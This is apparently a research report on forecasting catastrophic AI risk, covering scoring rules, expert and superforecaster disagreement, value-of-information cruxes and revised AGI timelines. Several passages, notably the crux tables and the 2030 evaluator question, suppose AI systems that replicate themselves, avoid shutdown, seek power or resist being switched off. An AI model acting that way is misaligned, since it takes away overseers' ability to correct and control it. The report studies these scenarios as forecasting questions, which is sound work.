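One way to forecast is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. The choice of class always depends partly on intuition, but for car insurance it might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these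 bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

The second way is to deduce a forecast from a trusted model. This works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical events. But nobody has a comparable model of how societies develop and control AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which would be easier to trust if the forecasters had a track record on similar questions.

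Such a record would be very hard to build, because years without a disaster do little to show whether a high or low forecast of a rare disaster is better. If one person gives a 5% chance of catastrophe in a century and another gives 0.1%, it would take about 60 independent centuries without a catastrophe to favour the second forecast by 20 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it heavily penalises very low forecasts if the event happens. If the catastrophe happened, the penalty would be 6.9 for the 0.1% forecast and 3.0 for the 5% forecast, whereas their Brier scores would be nearly equal. Logarithmic scoring might make forecasters more careful, but it doesn't help distinguish between them while no catastrophe occurs.

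Skilled forecasters disagree a lot in this area. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published its members' probabilities for possible precursors of existential risk. For unintentional biological or chemical disasters, three members gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and one comment under the figures consisted of the word "Vibes". The group combined the answers with a geometric mean and got 2.6%, whereas an ordinary average would have given 4.3%.

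The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". She compares one group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 with the XPT superforecasters' estimate of a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The different dates explain little of the gap, because a steady yearly risk would raise 2.1% by 2100 to only about 5% by 2200. But a wide spread doesn't prove that everyone is clueless. Experts and non-experts also disagreed about proliferation in 1997, and the experts' forecasts proved measurably better.

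Tetlock and colleagues argue, against sceptics of long-range forecasting, that giving good forecasters no weight at all means being certain that the past is no longer informative. This argument is fair when forecasters have a record on similar questions, but it is weaker for AI catastrophe because they have no such record.

Governments have to make decisions about AI however uncertain long-range forecasts are. For example, a restriction on AI might cost $50 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, the restriction is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if nobody states a number. LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree about the chance of catastrophe by 2100, but both put it well above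 0.5%, so their disagreement wouldn't affect this decision. It would matter a great deal for a measure that was worthwhile only above 4%.

Written estimates also let people see where they disree and when they were wrong. XPT participants recorded numerical forecasts in 2022, and without those numbers researchers could not have shown in 2025 that the participants had underestimated AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of this. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to companies, but they do object to basing public policy on them, because a government has to justify a burdensome restriction to people who reasonably disagree. An expert estimate that the risk is 5% isn't much of a justification, and the claim that the restriction cuts that risk by a tenth is a causal forecast with no better basis. Their objection therefore seems right about policies that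 depend on one particular number, but it is much weaker against using a range of explicit estimates to see which policies would work across that range.

### Estimating large disasters from small ones

If large AI disasters have no reference class, smaller ones might eventually supply one, which is part of the thinking behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project that includes Tetlock. AIRO's AI forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, according to Harford, so AI would account for less than three fifths of that risk. Because both AI figures are upper limits, we can't use them to calculate how the yearly AI risk changes after 2030.

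One way to get from small disasters to large ones is to assume a power law, which describes the sizes of many kinds of loss fairly well. If we start with disasters that kill at least a thousand people, the share that kill at least x people is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{1000}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800,000 times a thousand. If α is 0.5, about one in 900 of these disasters would grow that large.

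Small errors in α become very large errors when we extrapolate from disasters that kill a thousand people to ones that kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose twenty AI disasters had each killed at least a thousand people, and we estimated from them that α was 0.5. The 95% interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.72. The share of such disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity could then be anywhere between one in 45 and one in 17,500, a range of nearly 400-fold.

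The calculation also assumes that large disasters are small ones that escalated, but LEAP's panelists mostly expected smaller harms to have different causes from a global catastrophe. For example, a hundred power cuts caused by faulty software would be almost no evidence about the risk from an engineered pathogen. Some panelists expected small disasters to frighten governments into acting. If they are right, small disasters might make large ones less likely.

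The idea is more promising where the same mechanism produces losses of every size. For example, we could learn a good deal about very large AI-assisted cyberattacks from the frequency and cost of attacks a tenth as large. Smaller losses could also help us identify bad forecasters. If disasters to which AIRO gives a 10% chance keep happening half the time, nobody should rely on its 0.5% estimate. If they happen 10% of the time, we can be more confident in its forecasts of ordinary disasters, but its forecasts of the largest ones will still be untested.

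### What AI forecasters have yet to show

AIRO's figures depend on how well AI systems forecast. An AI forecaster is usually a language model like ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software that takes it through a long research process. On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI forecasters are now at least as good as top humans. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections in Nepal. By early September two AI models had taken the top places, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

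AI systems will readily answer questions about the 2040s. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one system whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to arrive at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because all three may have found the same evidence and reasoned in the same way. Two teams that forecast COVID-19 deaths in 2020 also agreed with each other, and their combined forecast was far too low.

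Answering conditional questions is a separate skill, and testing it is slow. A forecast of what happens if AI progress is rapid can be scored only if that rapid progress occurs. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, it takes about 500 questions to get 100 scores. When researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, almost as if they could not quite handle the concept of a condition. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below top superforecasters on these questions. They plan to have a proper benchmark within months.

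In the same conversations, the institute's experts said that telling an AI forecaster to adopt the outlook of people who expect very fast progress doesn't give a useful view of a rapid-progress world. They said the system just raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what would follow. This would be hard to detect from the answers alone, because long-range forecasts, such as those for 2100, could look quite sensible under "slow" and "rapid" scenarios without containing any reasoning about the scenarios.

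Both human and AI forecasters have also done unusually badly on AI itself, repeatedly underestimating the pace of progress. Some experts regard this as one large correlated mistake that need not recur. Others suspect that the method that usually works best, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting a little, is wrong for AI. If they are right, a system's excellent record on elections and oil prices could be a poor reason to trust its forecast of AI in 2050.

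Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal test of long-range skill as removing all knowledge of recent events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. A system that knew nothing about events after 1990 could forecast 2015, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day. The test would be difficult to do well, because any later fact left in the training data could look like foresight, and a model trained only on old text would have much less to learn from than a current one. A thousand questions about 1990 to 2015 would also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because so many of the answers depend on a few large events, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union.

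Tetlock and colleagues recommend simulations because real history happens only once, so we can't tell whether an event that failed to occur had a 5% chance or a far smaller one. The institute's researchers already use the strategy game Freeciv to test causal forecasts. They can replay the same position thousands of times and count how often a rare disaster follows, which would provide a way to score small probabilities over a long horizon. However, the game has a fixed list of technologies, so a system that forecasts it well has shown the kind of skill that the proliferation experts had in 1997, when they were forecasting the spread of a weapon that was already known.

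## The search for questions about 2030 that would change minds about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change what people believe about 2100. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project grew out of the XPT, where months of argument had persuaded almost nobody. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

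### Why the two groups disagreed

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute chose people whose views were far apart, the groups' medians don't show how common either view is.

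The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments apparently had little effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4.

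Some readers of the XPT results had suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, including one-on-one calls every two weeks. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

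A second possibility was that the groups expected different things by 2030, and a third was that they expected different things later. The long-term differences mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said never. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag well behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, against 4% for the concerned group.

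The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that they rely on theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. Both points seem fair, but neither settles whether AI is one of the exceptions.

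"Sceptic" is also a relative term. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Measuring the value of information

A question about 2030 is a useful crux if it could reasonably go either way and the answer would change a forecaster's long-run estimate. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and a forecaster would put the long-run risk at 6% if it happened and 1% if it didn't. Their starting estimate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%. The event would raise that by four percentage points and its absence would lower it by one, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 points. If the event had only a 1% chance but would still raise the estimate from 2% to 6%, the expected shift would be 0.08 points, which makes it a poor crux even though the event would be a useful warning if it happened.

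The institute's studies measure these shifts on a logarithmic scale, because many participants were working with very small probabilities. If U is the long-run catastrophe, C is the crux and p is the current estimate of U, the value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,p\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg C)\,\|\,p\big)$$

where

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

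D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a revised probability q is from the original p. The researchers then divide the result by its maximum possible value, which is what a forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The event with a 20% chance scores 8% of that maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The second move's logarithmic score is almost nine times as high as the first's, but dividing each score by its maximum makes the first move's about six times as high.

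### The best questions the collaboration found

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. A few questions received about an hour's work each. The table shows median answers to some of the most informative questions, with one popular but uninformative question at the end. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they do not exactly satisfy the law of total probability.

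| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned group's risk by 2100 (if yes, if no) | Sceptics' risk by 2100 (if yes, if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
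| XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem accept a theoretical solution | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants saw such a change as a sign of important new evidence than because they defer to their peers. The other leading questions hardly overlapped. Concerned participants wanted to know about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Much of the evidence that would change one group's views would therefore have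 little effect on the other's.

Even the best questions were only modestly informative. Each person's most informative question had a median score of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Questions about US growth and about a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed scored zero for the median member of each group.

The evaluator question narrowed the gap between the groups the most. The question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models had all three abilities. One of its two versions was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

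The median pair of participants for this question, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, illustrate how small the effect was. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluator found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

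Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22% and calculate that learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they convert to 1.2 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale; weighting the two gaps directly in points gives a reduction of about 1.0. Either way, more than 21 of the 22.7 points would remain.

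Even that one point depends on whose probability we use. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's possible later estimates must average to the present one. It falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. The expected gap therefore narrows only to the extent that Yael is overestimating the chance of a yes.

A crux therefore closes more of the gap when the two sides disagree sharply about how likely it is. Another pair, Flint and Riley, put the chance of the evaluator's finding at 1% and 55%, and their expected gap falls by about five points out of 29.

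For the median members of each group, most of the expected convergence also comes from a "no", which would make concerned participants a little less worried. Sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold after a "yes", but they don't expect one. They also couldn't coherently expect any question to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would mean their current estimate should already be above 0.1%.

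Some answers would push the groups further apart. If alignment researchers did not halve their estimates, Riley's own estimate would rise from 30% to 33.8%, while a sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% regardless. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if world growth exceeded 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

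There may be better questions that nobody thought of. The participants considered each question separately, so the results don't show what they would conclude if several surprising things happened at once. They may also have pictured different versions of the same event. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might imagine a system that resists governments' attempts to switch it off, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria.

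### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about a much longer period. Participants estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, reduce the human population by at least half, or lower average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

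The figures compared here differ in both definition and horizon. The survey also covered the broader outcomes before 2100, so the effects of definition and horizon can be separated.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Broader bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

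The broader definition accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' forecasts, but it widens the gap in percentage points. The longer horizon then reduces both. So the forecasts do converge over time, but only part of the change from 20% against 0.12% to 40% against 30% is due to the longer horizon.

The broader definition brings the two groups closer partly because it includes outcomes that sceptics take more seriously. For a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, the median sceptic gave 4% and the median concerned participant 2%. For AI intentionally causing extinction, the figures were 0.02% and 12%. The groups can therefore give similar totals while fearing quite different outcomes. They also disagree when the question includes disasters that many people would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity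 before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

The timing of the broader outcomes fits the models of risk from the start of this report quite well. The concerned group gave them a 3% chance between 2100 and 2200, and the sceptics gave 12%. From 2200 to 3023, the figures were 1% and 20%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years and no such outcome has happened yet, the concerned group's annual risk is about 0.56% this century and 0.05% in the next. The sceptics' annual risk rises slightly, from 0.10% to 0.14%, so it is higher than the concerned group's after 2100. Concerned participants seem to expect one dangerous transition, most of it before 2100, while sceptics seem to expect a lower risk that lasts for centuries.

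Nobody has shown skill at forecasting the year 3000, and the participants stressed how uncertain such forecasts are, so the result is more useful as a description of the disagreement than as a forecast. Much of the disagreement is about when AI will do serious harm, and questions that resolve in 2030 can provide only a little evidence about whether that happens in the 2050s or the 2250s.

### Questions from interviews with experts

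The institute also looked for better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed between May 2022 and October 2023, that starts with a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer asks what that person might see by, say, 2030 that would change the estimate, and then what they might see later if that happened. The answers form a tree of conditional probabilities.

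The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75, then around 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sources were equally good). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

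The top-scoring 2030 question was whether AI systems would take away many people's control over important parts of their lives. It would resolve positively if, for example, AI systems in one country froze the assets of 1% of the population for a year or kept 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, while questions about whether AI would make films or play chess well scored about zero.

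Most of that 3.55% came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens, and for them the question scored 25% of the maximum. Without this answer, the question's average would be about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would fall to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues defend including it because one outlier among eight may represent a real faction in a larger group. That's possible, but a sample of eight is too small to show whether others share the outlier's view.

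The design of the comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers told interviewees to look for events that would change their estimates, and offered $1,000 for the best questions. They then selected many of the finalists using quick judgements from the same eight superforecasters who later scored them. Platform users mostly choose questions because they find them interesting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should find better ones. Their study is decent evidence that such a search is worthwhile, but the figure of nine could easily change with different forecasters.

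All eight had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent. Both measure how much people say they would update, which may differ from how much they actually would. Several forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, such as putting a higher chance on the crux and extinction both happening than on extinction happening at all. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't say whether this was because of events or because the two had spent more time thinking through scenarios. If thinking alone can quadruple an estimate, answers given after 20 minutes are a weak guide to what someone would believe in 2030.

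Combinations of events were more informative than single ones. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes for four leading questions. On average, they would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7 if all four alarming events happened and by 0.3 if none did. However, two of the four questions don't resolve until 2050. The concerned experts, a separate group of 11, also found later questions more useful. Their best 2030 question scored 1.3% of the maximum, while a question on whether an aligned, highly general AI system would exist by 2070 scored 14.7%. Only five or six experts answered each of these questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference is large and fits the collaboration's results.

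The interviews also produced a different mix of subjects. By topic label (a question could have more than one), AI's capabilities and investment in AI made up 48% of the platform set and 36% of the interview set, while concrete harms made up 7% of the platform set and 20% of the interview set. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track capabilities and investment may be watching signals that are relatively uninformative about existential risk.

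### Where the cruxes stand in 2026

Most of the collaboration's questions stay open until the end of 2030, so they can resolve yes early but can't resolve no before then. This matters most for the evaluator question, because it would bring the groups' views closer mainly by resolving no. Most of its expected effect therefore can't happen for another four years.

Later surveys give some idea of how two of the other questions will resolve. The concerned group gave a 30% chance that, by 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. In mid-2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2.4% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Almost any extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so their median for extinction should be lower. The two groups of superforecasters are not identical, but this result doesn't suggest a shift towards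 5%. If the question resolves as no, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to about 17%.

Growth of 4% a year also looks unlikely. The median economist in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues expected less than that even with rapid AI progress. Whether growth reaches 4% is one of the easiest questions to track, but the median member of either group would learn nothing from the answer.

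People could still disagree about what a yes on the evaluator question meant. Models might devise a plausible plan for copying themselves in a laboratory and still be easy to shut down "in the wild", in the question's wording. One sceptic objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that the discovery would lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time. Others would be more worried, because powerful AI had come sooner than they expected.

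### Trusting a group on 2100 because it was right about 2030

When the Forecasting Research Institute published the collaboration, it left open how much we should trust one group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

An outsider's view of how well forecasting skill carries over from near-term questions to 2100 can matter as much as whether the near-term event happens. Suppose an outsider starts by trusting Riley and Flint equally, which puts the risk by 2100 at about 15%. Riley gave a 55% chance that an evaluator would find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and Flint gave 1%. If the evaluator does find this, the outsider should put about 98% of their trust in Riley on near-term questions. The outsider's estimate of the risk by 2100 then rises to 34% if all of that trust carries over, but only to 18% if none of it does. If the evaluator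 does not find this, the estimate falls to about 8% with full carry-over and 12.5% with none.

Being right about the pace of AI progress would do little to settle how dangerous AI is. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive work this century.

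How much to carry over should also depend on which forecasts the group got right. A correct forecast that AI systems would seek power despite their developers' efforts to prevent it should count for more than correct forecasts of test scores, because it would bear directly on whether AI develops goals that threaten people.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the participants once the 2030 questions resolve and comparing their new estimates for 2100 with the ones they said they would give. This would show whether people update as they expect to, but not whether the new estimates are any better.

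## Whether fast progress in 2025 and 2026 moved long-run forecasts

AI progress exceeded many expert forecasts in 2025 and 2026. Some forecasters made predictions about later decades both before and after those results, which allows an early check on whether near-term surprises change long-run forecasts. The best example is LEAP, which asked its panel in summer 2025 how much AI would matter by 2040 and repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

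### The panel's revised view of 2040

The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for the century (electricity), level 9 for the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 for the epoch (the rise of humans). Panelists divide their probability among the levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average level that the same people expected each time they answered.

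| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public hardly changed its forecasts, so its gap with the experts grew.

Much of the change was a shift up to level 8. In 2025, experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 and a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9. In 2026, those averages were 70% and 35%. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the level most often rated most likely rose from 7 to 8.

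These revisions are small given how quickly AI improved over those nine months. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast and 15%, about 40 people, went up by more than one level. The other 11%, about 29 people, went down by more than one level, so they expected much less of AI than they had nine months earlier. The institute's highlights don't include panelists' reasons for revising, so we can't tell whether they were reacting to new models, wider use of AI or something else.

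The scale measures only the size of AI's effect, so a higher level doesn't mean a worse outcome. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next twenty years to be positive.

### When the panel expects AGI

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

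The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a central date of 2047.

Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes it look closer than the panel thinks it is. After allowing for a 20% chance of no AGI this century, a forecaster with the experts' median answers would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

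The 2040 question was the first that LEAP had repeated, so these AGI dates cannot be compared with an earlier round. In older surveys of AI researchers, the median date moved from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The review does not settle whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future.

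The LEAP date of 2050 is 24 years from 2026, just as 2047 was 24 years from 2023. The two surveys asked different people and used different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. But someone who saw only these two dates could not rule out that experts tend to say "about 24 years" whatever AI can currently do.

### Short-range forecasts that results overtook

LEAP's near-term forecasts have sometimes gone out of date within weeks. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

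The score comes from one quarter's problems, and later sets could be harder. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems that at least one model could solve probably rose less. With so few problems, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was almost certainly too low, but it is unclear by how much.

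Before the survey closed, AI systems had reached or nearly reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts for METR's task time horizon. When Wave 8 opened on April 20, the longest software task that an AI system could complete 80% of the time took a skilled human about an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two.

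An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. If it instead doubled every four months, it would be above 6 hours by the end of 2026 and reach 8 hours in early 2027. The median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. So the panel underestimated AI progress, as participants in the XPT had when they forecast AI's scores on earlier tests.

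Most panelists had probably answered Wave 8 before METR published the Mythos figure, so only the LiveCodeBench result could have had much influence on the panel's revised view of 2040.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. But in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

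Part of the Metaculus change could come from time passing. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. Their median date is about three years away, and each year without the event moves it back by a year, even though their opinion hasn't changed. A median date that stays the same over a year can therefore reflect growing confidence, and one that moves back a few months doesn't necessarily reflect disappointment. The people who forecast on Metaculus also change over time, unlike the matched group in LEAP.

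The AI Futures Project forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These dates first moved later when the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years after the date in its previous model. A significant reason was that the new model assumed AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

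| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons for the April change. METR had revised its test suite, newer models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought the task time horizon was doubling about every four months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that revision alone would bring his date forward by about six months, a third of the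 total change.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

The largest revision came in November, after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks there estimated that AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect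 by November was less than 4%.

All the forecasters in the update now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, so the change since August is bigger than it appears in the table. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

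METR's estimate most directly contradicts the assumption that had moved the group's dates later in December 2025, which was that AI would do little to speed up research until it could fully automate coding. But outsiders can't check that estimate properly. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

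### Why the same news moves some forecasters and not others

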